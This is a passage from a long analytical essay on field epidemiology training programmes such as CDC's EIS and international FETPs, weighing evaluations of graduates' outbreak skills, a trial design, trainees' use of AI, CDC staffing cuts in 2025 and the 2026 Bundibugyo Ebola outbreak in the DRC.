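In the spring of 2020 the journalist Charles Duhigg argued in the New Yorker that Seattle had fared better than New York because its elected leaders let public health experts take the lead. Some of those experts had trained in the EIS, including Jeffrey Duchin, King County's health officer. The EIS teaches that in an emergency a trusted scientist should do most of the talking and that the message should be consistent. Seattle's politicians largely followed this advice. In New York, the mayor and the governor did most of the talking and disagreed in public. The mayor also resisted early closures that his health officials wanted.

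By June 2020 New York City had recorded roughly ten times as many COVID-19 deaths per person as King County. Seattle closed its schools on 12 March and New York on 16 March, but New York State's stay-at-home order took effect on 22 March, a day before Washington's governor announced his. If cases were doubling every three days, a four-day delay would multiply them by about 2.5, which is too little to account for a tenfold difference in deaths. Seattle's real lead was probably longer than the closure dates suggest, because its large employers had sent many people home in the first week of March, after the county advised it.

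But New York had other disadvantages. It is far more crowded than Seattle, its residents depend on the subway, and travellers from Europe had brought in the virus many times before anyone noticed. Seattle also had a warning from the deaths in Kirkland, which were in the news from the end of February.

The bigger problem for the EIS explanation is that New York had EIS-trained officials too. Marcelle Layton, who led the city health department's work on communicable diseases, was a former officer. Such officials are common in American public health. *Epidemic Intelligence Service Alumni in Public Health Leadership Roles* (Winquist et al., 2022) found that former officers made up 185 of the 353 people who held five kinds of senior post, including 61 of 175 state epidemiologists. With so many in senior posts, one can find an EIS graduate behind many successes and many failures. The comparison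 supports Duhigg's point that leaders should listen to their experts early, but it gives little reason to think that EIS training explains why one city did better.

### What the surveys of other countries' programmes found

CDC and TEPHINET, the global network of FETPs, surveyed the programmes twice. The first survey ran from 13 March to 15 April 2020, and 65 of the 88 invited programmes (74%) answered. *Field epidemiology training programs contribute to COVID-19 preparedness and response globally* reports that trainees or graduates helped with national coordination in 98% of those programmes, with surveillance and case investigation in 97%, at borders and airports in 92%, and with public communication in 82%. In Namibia, they ran a 24-hour telephone hotline for three weeks before other staff joined them.

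*Continuing Contributions of Field Epidemiology Training Programs to Global COVID-19 Response* (Bell, Mittendorf and colleagues, 2022) reports the later survey, which ran from February to July 2021 and received answers from 32 of 92 programmes (35%). These programmes had 2,300 current trainees and 7,372 graduates, including everyone whether or not they worked on COVID-19. Among the 29 programmes that answered both surveys, more reported taking part in the response in 2021 than in 2020, and some had begun to help with vaccination.

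These surveys are good evidence that health ministries knew about their FETPs and turned to them early. In some countries, trainees were working before the first case arrived. The surveys also show that the work went well beyond outbreak investigation, into logistics, laboratories and the training of other staff. But they counted a programme as engaged however many people it sent. The numbers given in publications are often small. For example, *Schools of public health as a cornerstone for pandemic preparedness and response* mentions 25 field-epidemiology trainees in Uganda's COVID-19 workforce.

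The surveys can't show whether the work was effective. Programme directors described their own programmes, and Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the directors had a motive to exaggerate. The 2020 survey also included no countries without an FETP for comparison. Having an FETP doesn't guarantee that a country can respond to an outbreak. Reviewers for WHO's Joint External Evaluation gave Yemen one of its best scores for its workforce, partly because it had two levels of FETP, but found that it had little or no capacity to respond.

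For *Awareness and Preparedness of Field Epidemiology Training Program Graduates* (2020), Al Nsour, Khader and colleagues emailed an online questionnaire to graduates across the Eastern Mediterranean in March 2020. They analysed 57 replies from Jordan, Sudan and Yemen, since few people had answered elsewhere, and did not report a response rate. Of the 57, 95% had worked on an earlier outbreak or health emergency, and 81% felt well prepared for COVID-19. Only 46% thought their country was prepared.

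| Country | Replies | On a COVID-19 rapid response team | Highly confident of handling suspected patients | Thought the country was prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20 | 85% | 40% | 60% |
| Sudan | 13 | 54% | 69% | 23% |
| Yemen | 24 | 21% | 71% | 46% |

The Jordanians were the most likely to be on a response team and the least likely to feel highly confident. Sudan and Yemen were not yet reporting cases. With so few replies this may be chance, but it is still a reason not to treat confidence as a measure of readiness. Al Nsour and colleagues conclude that the graduates were "fully aware" of the disease's epidemiology, yet a third of them did not say that an infected person might have no symptoms. Few people anywhere understood the importance of symptomless infection in March 2020, when investigators in King County were learning it.

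### Other outbreaks and the training of new people

The pandemic took people out of training when countries needed more field epidemiologists. Sierra Leone suspended its FETP's core training as soon as it had a COVID-19 case and sent all 15 Intermediate trainees and 40 graduates to the response. The trainees presumably learned a great deal, but about one disease. The programme's people also dealt with outbreaks of measles, monkeypox, rabies, Lassa fever and polio during the pandemic, so ordinary work did not stop completely.

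Training recovered in much of West Africa. *COVID-19 pandemic response and Field Epidemiology and Laboratory Training Programs in ECOWAS* (Lokossou, Adeke and colleagues, 2024) reviewed programmes in the 15 countries of the region's economic community. Between 2019 and March 2022, the number of Frontline graduates rose from 2,996 to 4,271, Intermediate graduates from 41 to 380, and Advanced graduates from 409 to 802. Some programmes moved classes and mentoring online. Progress was uneven, and Benin added no graduates at any level. The countries reported these figures themselves, and no outside expert checked them.

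By the usual standard, the region had 1,182 field epidemiologists and needed 2,042, so it had reached 58% of the target. This overstates the coverage, because Ghana, Liberia, Sierra Leone and The Gambia together had 188 more than their own targets. A surplus in Liberia does not fill a vacancy in Niger:

- field epidemiologists counted only up to each country's target = 1,182 − 188 = 994
- share of the regional target = 994 ÷ 2,042 = about 49%

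The number of epidemiologists in US state health departments rose by 23% between 2017 and 2021. Arrazola and Auer found that most of the increase was in people working on COVID-19, while the number in some other programmes fell. The growth therefore did not necessarily give states more people to work on food poisoning or tuberculosis.

The EIS kept recruiting and returned to a wide range of work. It took 69 officers in 2021 and 86 in 2022. Competition had weakened, with 327 applicants for the 2022 class, compared with more than 500 a year for a similar number of places before the pandemic. According to the 2022 update, the two serving classes completed 197 deployments, which lasted 29 days on average. CDC's 2019 page *How We Serve* put the usual number at more than 200 a year.

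Officers in those classes investigated polio in Rockland County, New York, a fuel leak that contaminated drinking water in Hawaii, suicides in Ohio, and kidney injury among children in The Gambia. They also worked on the 2022 mpox outbreak. CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2023 Annual Update* (2023) shows an officer in East Palestine, Ohio, helping assess residents' exposure to chemicals after a train derailment. The corps then had 172 officers.

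## Attempts to measure whether casework builds and keeps skill, 2016 to 2026

Counts of deployments, such as CDC's record of its Epi-Aids, measure how busy a corps is. Finding out whether casework makes people better investigators, and whether they keep that skill, requires following them after training. Three evaluations published in 2026, from Canada, Papua New Guinea and Germany, did part of this by asking graduates what outbreak work they had done since they left and how well prepared they felt.

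### Outbreak work after graduation

The Canadian programme takes about six people a year, pays them for two years and can send them at short notice to any part of the country that asks for help. *Strengthening field epidemiology capacity in Canada* (Flint, Marcynuk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the 35 people who finished the programme between 2018 and 2023. Twenty-four replied, though some skipped questions. The 22 who described their training had investigated 145 outbreaks, an average of 6.6 each. The range was 1 to 50, and the average falls to about 4.5 without the person who reported 50.

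Graduates did much less of this work. Only 13 of 20 had taken part in any field investigation since leaving the programme. Together they had investigated 48 outbreaks, which the paper gives as about one per graduate every two years. That rate looks too low, because 48 outbreaks among 20 people is 2.4 each, and people who graduated between 2018 and 2023 would have been out of the programme for about three years on average:

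- during training = 145 ÷ 22 ÷ 2 = about 3.3 outbreaks a year
- after graduation, as published = 0.5 a year
- after graduation, recalculated = 48 ÷ 20 ÷ 3 = 0.8 a year

By either figure, graduates investigated outbreaks at no more than a quarter of their earlier rate. Their jobs explain much of the fall. Most worked for the national public health agency, and more than half had become supervisors or managers. In some workplaces, only senior staff led investigations. Four graduates had gone to help elsewhere in Canada and one had gone abroad. One graduate said that opportunities to deploy "dry up pretty quickly".

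Eleven of the 20 (55%) agreed that the programme had adequately prepared them for field investigations, a lower share than for surveillance, data analysis or communication. Yet 19 of the 20 were confident they could lead a small outbreak investigation, and 17 that they could lead a large one across several jurisdictions. These answers are hard to reconcile. The seven who had done no fieldwork since graduating may have felt unable to judge how well the programme had prepared them. The pandemic also gave some trainees much work on one disease and little on others, and one still felt "green" at ordinary outbreak investigation.

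Graduates in Papua New Guinea stayed much more involved in outbreak work. Their programme was a two-year course for health workers who had already completed Intermediate training, but COVID-19 extended it to more than three and a half years. Of the 30 trainees, 17 graduated in late 2022, and all 17 answered a survey about 14 months later. *Building epidemiological capacity to strengthen health systems* reports that they had investigated 55 outbreaks since graduating and had led 37 of those investigations, though three of the 17 had investigated none.

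The paper's average of 1.8 outbreaks per graduate per year also looks too low. Fifty-five outbreaks among 17 people in 14 months is about 2.8 each per year. The mistake may have come from dividing 55 by the 30 people who started the course, which gives 1.8. But the total may count an outbreak twice if two graduates worked on it.

*Thirty years of an advanced field epidemiology training programme* (Brinkwirth, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), the German evaluation, covers a much longer period. Of the 126 people who had graduated since the programme began in 1996, 91 responded. Sixty-four had helped to manage an outbreak or another health crisis since graduating, 56 of them more than once, and 23 had not.

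| | Canada | Papua New Guinea | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates who answered | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 | 91 of 126 |
| Had done outbreak or crisis work since graduating | 13 of 20 (65%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | 64 of 91 (70%) |
| Felt prepared | 11 of 20 (55%), for field investigations | 15 of 17 (88%), very confident of investigating an outbreak | 68 of 91 (75%), for future crises |

The questions differed, so the figures in the last row can't be ranked against each other. In Germany, 19 people (21%) felt hardly prepared or not prepared at all for a future crisis.

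### What this means for an alumni reserve

Whether graduates keep practising seems to depend more on their later jobs than on their certificates. Fifteen of the 17 graduates in Papua New Guinea were Health Extension Officers, who have clinical training and often run health centres or local health programmes. Most worked for a province or district, so they encountered outbreaks in their ordinary work, whereas a Canadian graduate with a desk job at the national agency has to be sent to an outbreak.

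A government that plans to call up former trainees therefore needs to know what they have done recently. On the Canadian figures, about a third of them would have done no fieldwork since graduating. Canadian graduates suggested a roster for deployments and refresher courses, and the managers who now employ them also wanted them to deploy more often. All 24 respondents kept in touch with other graduates, so the contacts already exist. It is less certain that graduates would be willing to deploy, because some people who trained during the pandemic took leave for their mental health, and some still reported burnout after graduating.

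None of the three evaluations tested whether investigators lose skill when they practise less. Someone who investigated seven outbreaks in training might still do it well after five years with little practice. In the German study, doctors reported losing clinical skills during their two years of epidemiology training, which hints that former investigators may also lose some skill after several years away from outbreaks. But this is a few people's impression of a different skill. Brinkwirth and colleagues also pooled the answers on preparedness from people who had started the programme between 1996 and 2023, so their overall figure can't show whether earlier graduates felt less ready.

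### Confidence in place of tests

The Canadian and Papua New Guinean evaluations both used Kirkpatrick's four levels, a standard framework for assessing whether trainees liked the course, learned from it and behaved differently at work, and whether their organisations benefited. Both measured learning by asking graduates how confident they felt, although a test would be the obvious method.

In Papua New Guinea the survey also asked which tasks graduates had applied in their work. The table shows six of the fifteen tasks.

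| Task | Very confident (of 17) | Had applied it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a line listing | 16 | 15 |
| Investigating an outbreak | 15 | 14 |
| Evaluating a surveillance system | 10 | 8 |
| Designing and carrying out a study | 5 | 6 |
| Writing a policy brief | 1 | 5 |
| Writing a paper for a journal | 1 | 2 |

Graduates were most confident in the tasks they did most. Practice may have maintained their skill, but the same pattern would appear if they avoided tasks they found difficult, or if their jobs seldom called for research and the course had taught it less thoroughly. All of them had worked in health for more than five years before the course, and nearly half for more than fifteen, so they may already have had some of that confidence. Confidence is also a poor measure of competence, as the COVID-19 survey of graduates in Jordan, Sudan and Yemen suggested.

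Supervisors' and managers' opinions provide a little more evidence. The Canadian team interviewed 15 supervisors from trainees' placements and 13 current managers, who were nearly all complimentary and gave specific examples. One trainee had drafted an outbreak protocol that later became her host organisation's official document. In Papua New Guinea, a senior manager described a graduate who took charge of sampling and public education after a large methanol poisoning and wrote one of the best reports the manager had seen. This is good evidence that graduates do useful work. However, the Canadian graduates nominated the managers, and a struggling graduate had little reason to nominate a critical one.

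The programmes also choose capable people. Canadian trainees had worked in public health for an average of 4.7 years before they started, and about a third of German trainees already had postgraduate qualifications in more than one discipline. Many would probably have become good investigators without the programmes. Brinkwirth and colleagues acknowledge this and say their figures on careers and leadership are not evidence that the programme caused those outcomes.

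The evaluators were also not entirely independent. The Canadian programme commissioned its own evaluation, and some of the authors worked for the agency that runs it, though an outsider conducted the interviews. In Papua New Guinea, the lead author had helped design and teach the course. The German authors all work for the institute that runs the programme they evaluated. These ties gave the evaluators reasons to hope for a good result, but they don't mean the figures are wrong, and all three papers disclose them.

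The risk is greatest when evaluators move from counting activities to claiming effects. *Yemen Advanced Field Epidemiology Training Program* (Abduljalil, Al Kohlani and colleagues, 2023), written entirely by people from the programme, counts more than 171 outbreak investigations. It also concludes, from interviews and a group discussion with staff, that the programme helped to save lives. That may well be true, but interviews cannot establish how many people would have died without the programme.

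The evaluation in Papua New Guinea also draws a conclusion that goes beyond its evidence. It used contribution analysis, in which evaluators set out how a programme is supposed to work, check whether each step happened in the expected order, and look for other explanations. The method is cheap and can expose an implausible account of how a programme worked, but it can't show how large an effect was. The paper still concludes that the programme was "necessary and highly influential", although showing that it was necessary would require knowing what similar districts achieved without it.

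### Evaluations with a stronger design

Researchers have criticised this evidence for years. *The United Kingdom Field Epidemiology Training Programme* (Dey, Brown and colleagues, 2019) noted that most evaluations measured only process, although funders might want evidence of impact. *Evaluation of field epidemiology training programs* (Al Nsour, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2024) searched three databases and found only 12 relevant studies. Flint, the lead author of the Canadian and Papua New Guinean evaluations, was also lead author of a 2025 review that found 16 studies published by the end of 2022. Fourteen were descriptive, and only four discussed whether the programme or something else had caused the results.

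*Evaluation of Advanced Field Epidemiology Training Programs in the Eastern Mediterranean Region* (Al Nsour, Khader and colleagues, 2021) is a typical example. The survey covered 166 graduates, a large number for this field, but they reported their own practices and judged their own skill.

An Ethiopian study by Kebebew and colleagues compared district surveillance officers who had taken Frontline training with untrained officers in similar posts. Flint and colleagues list better knowledge, data analysis and report writing among its findings. The comparison group brings the study much closer to showing what the training adds. But the researchers compared the officers only once, after the training, and the trained group may have been better to begin with, because a health ministry has good reasons to send its most promising staff on a course.

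In Kenya, Macharia and colleagues mapped where Frontline graduates worked from 2014 to 2017 and looked for an association with how complete and timely disease reports were in each area, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But better-run areas may attract more graduates, and other surveillance reforms could have improved reporting in the same years.

A separate Kenyan study, by Roka and colleagues, comes closest to testing whether skill lasts. When Frontline graduates finished their training, and again after six, twelve and eighteen months, the researchers asked about their practices at work, such as whether they reported on time. The study had no untrained group for comparison. Good habits that last eighteen months are encouraging, but reporting on time is much simpler than investigating an outbreak.

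Evaluators in South Korea and Tanzania tested trainees' knowledge, and Volkov and colleagues had experts grade the summaries that trainees from several countries submitted to conferences. A written test can show whether someone knows what a case definition is, but it is less likely to show whether they would notice a bad one while tired and under pressure from a local official. A conference summary may reflect the supervisor's work as much as the trainee's.

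These studies evaluated whole programmes, so they can't separate the effect of casework from that of lectures, mentors or a respected certificate. Flint and colleagues excluded papers about a single part of a programme, so their review would not include a good study of casework alone, if one exists. They also knew of confidential, unpublished evaluations and suspected that unfavourable ones were more likely to stay unpublished.

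The same gap makes it hard to judge value for money. Katz and colleagues' model budget was about $40,000 a year per trainee, but the cost per graduate depends on how many finish. In Germany 95% finished, not counting those still in training, compared with 17 of 30 (57%) in Papua New Guinea. That lower rate would make each graduate cost about three-quarters more than if everyone had finished, although those who left had still received some training. To judge whether either programme is worth the money, a government would also need to know how much better its graduates perform than the people who would otherwise do the work.

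### The 7-1-7 target

Evaluators can measure performance from outbreak records instead of graduates' self-reports. Under the 7-1-7 target, a country has seven days to detect an outbreak after it starts, one day to notify public health authorities and seven more days to get the first response measures in place. In 2014 Guinea missed the seven-day detection limit for Ebola by nearly three months, while Nigeria confirmed its first case and opened an operations centre within three days of the patient's arrival.

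The Nigerian case also shows why the target can't directly test investigators. Hospital staff's suspicion and the laboratory's speed account for most of those three days. A district could fail despite excellent field epidemiologists if it had no transport for blood samples, and a good laboratory nearby could let a district with mediocre ones pass.

Improving a district's staff could worsen its score on the first seven days for a while. Investigators usually work out afterwards when an outbreak began, by tracing cases back to the earliest one. A careful team may find an earlier patient whom a less careful team would miss, which makes detection look slower. Trained officers may also find small outbreaks that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, and find some of them late.

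Researchers can manage these problems if they compare many districts and have outsiders set the start dates by the same rules everywhere. The response interval is probably the most useful of the three for judging a field-epidemiology corps, because it covers work that corps members do or direct. The Kenyan study of reporting already used a related measure, the punctuality of routine reports.

### Casework when software does some of the analysis

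Trainees now do part of their analysis with artificial intelligence (AI). Smith, Girin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) in action*, surveyed the Canadian, American and European programmes over eleven days in late 2024. Of 220 trainees, 105 replied, and 69 of those (66%) used AI in their work: 32 of 36 in the European programme, 30 of 56 in the EIS and 7 of 13 in the Canadian programme. Keen users may have been more likely to reply. The share among all 220 trainees could be anywhere from 31%, if none of those who did not reply used AI, to 84%, if all of them did.

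Of the 69 respondents who used AI, 63 used it to find errors in their code and 52 to write code. Only 19 asked it to suggest methods of analysis, and four asked it to suggest research questions. Half of all respondents were in their first year, and only 21 of the 105 had received any training in how to use AI. The tools have improved greatly since then, so trainees probably use them more now and for more of the analysis.

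Smith and colleagues, who include leaders of the three programmes, think that trainees should learn to use AI but worry that relying on it too much could hinder their learning. Some of the trainees shared this worry. In the Oswego church supper case, software can quickly calculate the attack rates for all fourteen foods, and a trainee loses little by not doing the division. It is harder to learn why the chocolate ice cream only seemed to protect people. A trainee who accepts an AI's table and fluent explanation may never learn to be suspicious of such a result.

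AI could also help trainees learn. Users told Smith and colleagues that it saved them time and taught them new programming techniques. If trainees spend the saved hours interviewing patients and looking for missing cases, they may learn more of the skills specific to fieldwork. Casework would then still build skills, though somewhat different ones from those earlier officers acquired. The survey measured how trainees used AI and how they felt about it, so it can't show which effect is larger.

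AI also makes some existing measures of skill less reliable. Twenty of the 69 users had it draft text for conference summaries and other written work, the kind of material Volkov and colleagues had graded. CDC's own reports improved partly because officers got computers, and anyone who judges trainees by their reports today could likewise mistake the effect of better software for greater skill in investigation.

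### A study that could answer the question

A trial could test much of the claim about readiness. Researchers would assign people who had just finished a two-year programme to one of three groups by lottery. Alongside their normal jobs, the first group would join at least two real outbreak investigations a year, the number Ijaz and colleagues proposed for rapid response teams. The second would do two simulated investigations a year, and the third would get no extra practice. A lottery would be reasonably fair, since the Canadian graduates already want more deployments than they can get.

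Everyone would take the same kind of test at the start and again after one, three and five years. It would have to be harder than a classroom exercise with a finished line listing. Participants would decide whom to interview, write their own case definition and choose which laboratory tests to request. The scenario would contain traps, such as a witness nobody had interviewed or a food that only seemed protective. Examiners would score the results without knowing which group each person belonged to. Participants would do some tasks with AI and some without, and a few of the AI's answers would contain deliberate errors.

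The trial would need a fair number of people. Suppose that it had to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, a moderate effect relative to how widely individual scores vary. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size:

- people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5² = about 63
- people in three groups = 63 × 3 = 189

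Canada alone would need more than thirty years to train that many. But the three programmes in the AI survey together had 220 trainees in late 2024, or about 110 finishing each year. Three years of graduates would be enough even if two-fifths declined or dropped out, and the programmes have already run a study together.

An investigation can take weeks and a drill a day or two, so if the first group did best, the extra hours might still be the reason, rather than the real cases. Researchers could record the hours and lengthen the drills. Some people in the third group would meet outbreaks in their ordinary jobs, which would make the groups more alike and any benefit of casework harder to see.

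The trial would show whether practice keeps skill, but testing whether casework builds skill requires a comparison during training. Canadian trainees' totals already ranged from 1 to 50 outbreaks, but the busiest trainees may also have had the best supervisors. Programmes could assign some trainees to busy or quiet placements by lottery and give them all the same test at the beginning and end. For Frontline courses, a ministry that can't train every district at once could choose the order by lottery, then compare response times in trained districts with those in districts still waiting.

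Researchers would find it hardest to test whether skill carries over to a major emergency, because they can't schedule one. They could agree in advance on how supervisors would assess the people sent to one, and not tell the supervisors which group each person had been in. If no major emergency came within five years, they would have to rely on a simulated one.

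## Cuts at the CDC and the Ebola outbreak of 2026

On 14 February 2025, officials told the EIS class of 2024 to expect termination emails that afternoon. The Trump administration was dismissing probationary federal employees across the government, who were too new in their jobs to have full protection. The Japan Times reported that the corps had about 140 officers in two classes, and that about 30 were safe for the moment because the US Public Health Service had hired them by a different route. The dismissals apparently never took effect. On 20 February, Healio's *CDC disease detectives ‘remain in their positions,’ agency says* (2025) carried a CDC statement that no EIS officer had lost a job.

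The administration spared the trainees, but CDC lost other people that week. Officials had expected to lose nearly 1,300 probationary employees, but the final number was closer to 700, according to Newsday (2025). CBS News' *CDC disease detectives exempted from Trump hiring freeze, averting cut to program* reported that many of those dismissed had only recently taken full-time jobs after finishing fellowships like the EIS.

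Much larger layoffs followed in April. Government Executive's *CDC has shed one-quarter of staff* (2025) reports that CDC issued 2,400 layoff notices, part of 10,000 layoffs across its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS). By June, CDC had withdrawn about 800 notices. More than 500 employees had also retired, about 180 had taken a buyout and more than 400 had accepted paid leave until their resignations took effect. The agency said it had lost a net 24% of its staff since January.

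A hiring freeze also threatened the next EIS class. At the corps' annual conference in April, new officers matched with their posts before HHS had agreed to let CDC hire them, and most needed to move to a new town by 30 June. HHS granted an exemption in May.

On 10 October, during a government shutdown, more than 1,300 CDC employees received layoff notices. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, relayed anonymous reports that 70 of them were EIS officers. If so, nearly three-quarters of the 95-officer corps received notices. By the next morning HHS had withdrawn about 700 notices, and an official blamed a coding error. About 600 other CDC employees were still out of work the following Monday. *Hundreds of CDC ‘disease detectives’ fired—then reinstated—in mass layoffs* (Swenson and Aleccia, 2025) quotes Anne Schuchat, a former deputy head of CDC, who had been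 in touch with EIS officers who were dismissed and then reinstated. Given the size of the corps, the "hundreds" in the headline can't all have been EIS officers. By the middle of 2026, according to Federal News Network, CDC's workforce was about 27% smaller than in fiscal 2024.

### A corps half its former size

The EIS survived every round of dismissals but had become much smaller. CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026) gives the latest class sizes. The 2023 class size is calculated as the 172 officers then serving minus the 86 in the 2022 class.

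| Class | Officers | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 71 | not given |
| 2022 | 86 | 327 |
| 2023 | 86 | not given |
| 2024 | 48, counted in July 2025 | not given |
| 2025 | 47 | 340 |
| 2026 | 40 | 274 |

If nobody left early, 87 officers were serving from July 2026, about half as many as in 2023. The timing shows that the cuts of 2025 did not cause most of the fall. The class of 2024 started work six months before the administration took office, and it had only about 54 members if about 140 officers were serving in February 2025 and 86 of them belonged to the class of 2023. The corps had also shrunk before. Infectious Disease News' *What are the downstream effects of smaller EIS class sizes?* (2017) reported that CDC had cut the 2017 class by ten because of budget concerns.

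The cuts may still have discouraged applicants, whose number fell by 19% between the 2025 and 2026 classes. But the CDC had nearly seven applicants for each place in 2026, compared with fewer than four in 2022, so it could be selective.

The officers' postings changed too. State, local and other outside health agencies received 16 of the 48 officers in the class of 2024 and 26 of the 47 in the class of 2025. CDC's Global Health Center received five from the earlier class and one from the later. So more officers were working where ordinary American outbreaks are first reported, and fewer were learning to work abroad.

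CDC's update describes four Epi-Aids from fiscal 2025: measles in Texas, severe reactions to an injected antibiotic in Alabama, drug overdoses in Maryland, and bats in a lodge at Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming. Their serial numbers are 2, 5, 9 and 11. If CDC numbers Epi-Aids consecutively and these four are spread through the year, the total was probably far below the 81 a year in 2005–2014. Four examples are too few to be sure, and CDC may have picked them from one part of the year. But a large fall would matter for the claim about readiness, because the officers still in the corps would have had much less practice.

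### Lost money for training abroad

It is harder to say how much FETPs in other countries lost. Their American money often came through campaigns against particular diseases, and much of CDC's work abroad depends on one such campaign, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR). *US funding cuts have hampered response to the deadly Ebola crisis*, by Kent and Hansler, cites health policy analysts who said the State Department had withheld roughly $700 million of PEPFAR money from CDC in 2026. A department spokesperson disputed this and said the money was still flowing. A CDC expert told Kent and Hansler that HIV money also pays for laboratories and surveillance, and that the agency's teams in east and central Africa were "definitely depleted".

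A shortfall of that size could easily affect FETPs, but it doesn't mean that any particular programme closed. Published totals of people trained rose from about 22,000 in August 2025 to 25,000 in June 2026, so training evidently continued somewhere, although the totals come from different organisations and may not be comparable. A programme can also finish a class it has already paid for and then not start the next one, so any damage could take two years to show in the number of graduates.

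### An outbreak already large when officials declared it

The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared an Ebola outbreak on 15 May 2026. The first death health officials have linked to it occurred on 20 April in the north-eastern province of Ituri, and WHO said the virus could have been spreading for months before that. CDC's early count was 10 confirmed and 336 suspected cases in the DRC and two confirmed cases in Uganda, whereas Nigeria's 2014 outbreak started with one known patient.

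The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* explains that the tests most widely available in the DRC do not reliably detect it. Once health workers suspected an outbreak, they had to send samples from Ituri to the national laboratory in Kinshasa, more than a thousand miles away. At a briefing on 5 June, CDC said clusters of sick health workers had first revealed the outbreak, so it had probably passed through clinics unrecognised.

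The table combines counts from five sources: Michaud and Kates's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026); Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues' *Characteristics and Monitoring of the 2026 Outbreak of Ebola Disease* (2026); WHO's September figures, as reported in The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026); WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026); and Herriman's *Ebola outbreak update as of December 1* (2026). The July figures may include a few cases from Uganda.

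| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Deaths | New cases per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | 3,200 | 1,405 | |
| 21 August | 5,458 | 2,606 | 84 |
| 23 September | 7,890 | 3,799 | 74 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 | 68 |
| 1 December | 12,484 | 6,162 | 62 |

By December the outbreak was the second largest on record, after the West African epidemic of 2014–2016. New cases were falling slowly, but some of that decline may reflect limited testing, because in August laboratories were testing only 72% of the alerts that health workers had judged credible. Reuters' *Congo’s Ebola cases exceed 12,000 as responders struggle to contain outbreak* also reports that an analysis of satellite images suggested many uncounted deaths in two of the worst-affected areas.

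### Who did the investigating

The Congolese health ministry collected the figures and published daily reports. Its investigators had as much recent practice with Ebola as anyone in the world, since this was the country's 17th outbreak and the previous one had ended only in December 2025. CDC had borrowed Congolese field epidemiologists for Guinea in 2014. If practice alone kept a country ready, the DRC should have done well.

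Kabasele and colleagues, who worked on CDC's response, compared the ministry's figures with the levels needed to end an outbreak. Most of their figures are averages for the three weeks to 21 August.

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts listed for each case | at least 20 | 10.6 |
| Contact tracing completed | over 95% | 82% |
| New cases already listed as contacts | over 90% | 15–20% (reported 12 July) |
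| Alerts investigated within 24 hours | over 90% | 83% (reported 5 August) |
| Ebola deaths outside a treatment unit | none | 59% |
| Affected health zones with a safe-burial team | 100% | 49% |

The third row shows that at most one in five new patients had been listed as a contact, so tracers had no chance to isolate the rest before they infected others. The share listed was still only 15% in November, according to Reuters. Investigators answered most alerts quickly, which suggests that the available staff were working reasonably well, but they were hearing about only part of the epidemic.

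A rough calculation shows how many people proper tracing would have required in the autumn, when the DRC was confirming about 68 cases a day. It assumes that a tracer can visit ten contacts a day:

- contacts to visit each day = 68 cases × 20 contacts × 21 days = 28,560
- tracers needed = 28,560 ÷ 10 = about 2,860

Most of these people wouldn't need two years of training, but they would need supervisors, transport, pay and safe roads. Field epidemiologists would be more useful directing them than making the visits themselves.

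By November, WHO considered insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. *Deaths in Congo’s Ebola outbreak reach 6,000 as health workers endure attacks* (Kitsa Musayi, 2026) describes an attack in the city of Beni on 29 November. Young people chased the vehicles of visiting Ebola workers and then stoned a health centre that did not treat Ebola patients, where a fire broke out. In Ituri, fighting had kept teams out of some communities the week before.

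Other countries did much better with smaller outbreaks. CDC (2026) reports that Uganda had 21 confirmed and probable cases, the last of them in June. In October a man travelled from the DRC through Uganda to Nairobi, where he died in an isolation unit. Kenya then found eight more cases among his relatives and the health workers who had treated him. All eight were already in quarantine when diagnosed, which is what contact tracing is meant to achieve. Nigeria had one case, a woman who had flown in from Uganda, and all 62 of her contacts completed 21 days of quarantine without a further confirmed case.

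All three countries have FETPs, and their graduates may well have done much of this work, but the published counts don't show who traced the contacts. Like Nigeria in 2014, the three countries also had the advantage of watching for a disease everyone knew was nearby and having few enough cases to follow each one.

CDC opened its emergency operations centre on 17 May, two days after laboratories confirmed the first cases. It had more than 230 staff working on the response by 29 May, in the field and at home, and about 500 by November, including more than 120 in the affected countries. CDC's teams helped with epidemiology, laboratory work and operations. These totals don't separate out the EIS, but the whole corps could have made up at most about a sixth of the 500.

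CDC needed staff at American airports, among other places. At a meeting on 28 May, Chris Braden, the acting head of the CDC centre responsible for Ebola, urged his employees to volunteer and called airport screening an immediate need. According to a staff email reported by the Miami Herald, volunteers whose supervisors could spare them would watch arriving passengers for signs of illness, take temperatures and refer suspected cases for assessment.

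CDC also used volunteers in 2014, when it was larger, so the call for volunteers doesn't by itself show that the agency was short of investigators. But screening takes people away from other work. Peggy Honein, who directs a division of the same centre, told the meeting that staff would have to balance the response with their ordinary duties for six to twelve months. She also said the agency badly needed better information from inside the affected area, which an airport volunteer can't provide.

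### The dispute over the American response

Critics argued that the administration had left the United States almost absent from the response. The Real News Network's *As Ebola Virus Spreads We See the Terrifying Effects* cites Friends of USAID, a group mainly of former employees of the US Agency for International Development, which the administration dissolved in 2025. The group estimates that more than 30 CDC experts and about 140 people from USAID worked on the Congolese outbreak of 2018. In 2026, critics counted one CDC employee on the ground.

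CDC's incident manager, Satish Pillai, gave very different figures in May, when he said the agency had nearly 30 staff in the DRC and 100 in Uganda. In June he said 23 field staff were supporting the Congolese investigations and more than 125 people were working across the two countries. The two sides' figures may be compatible, because Pillai was counting everyone in CDC's offices in the two countries, where the agency had worked for decades, while the critics may have counted only people who were new or close to the outbreak. Most of CDC's people were in Uganda, although nearly all the cases were in the DRC.

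Michaud and Kates, of the health policy organisation KFF, compared the response with the responses to the two earlier large outbreaks. The table gives some of their findings.

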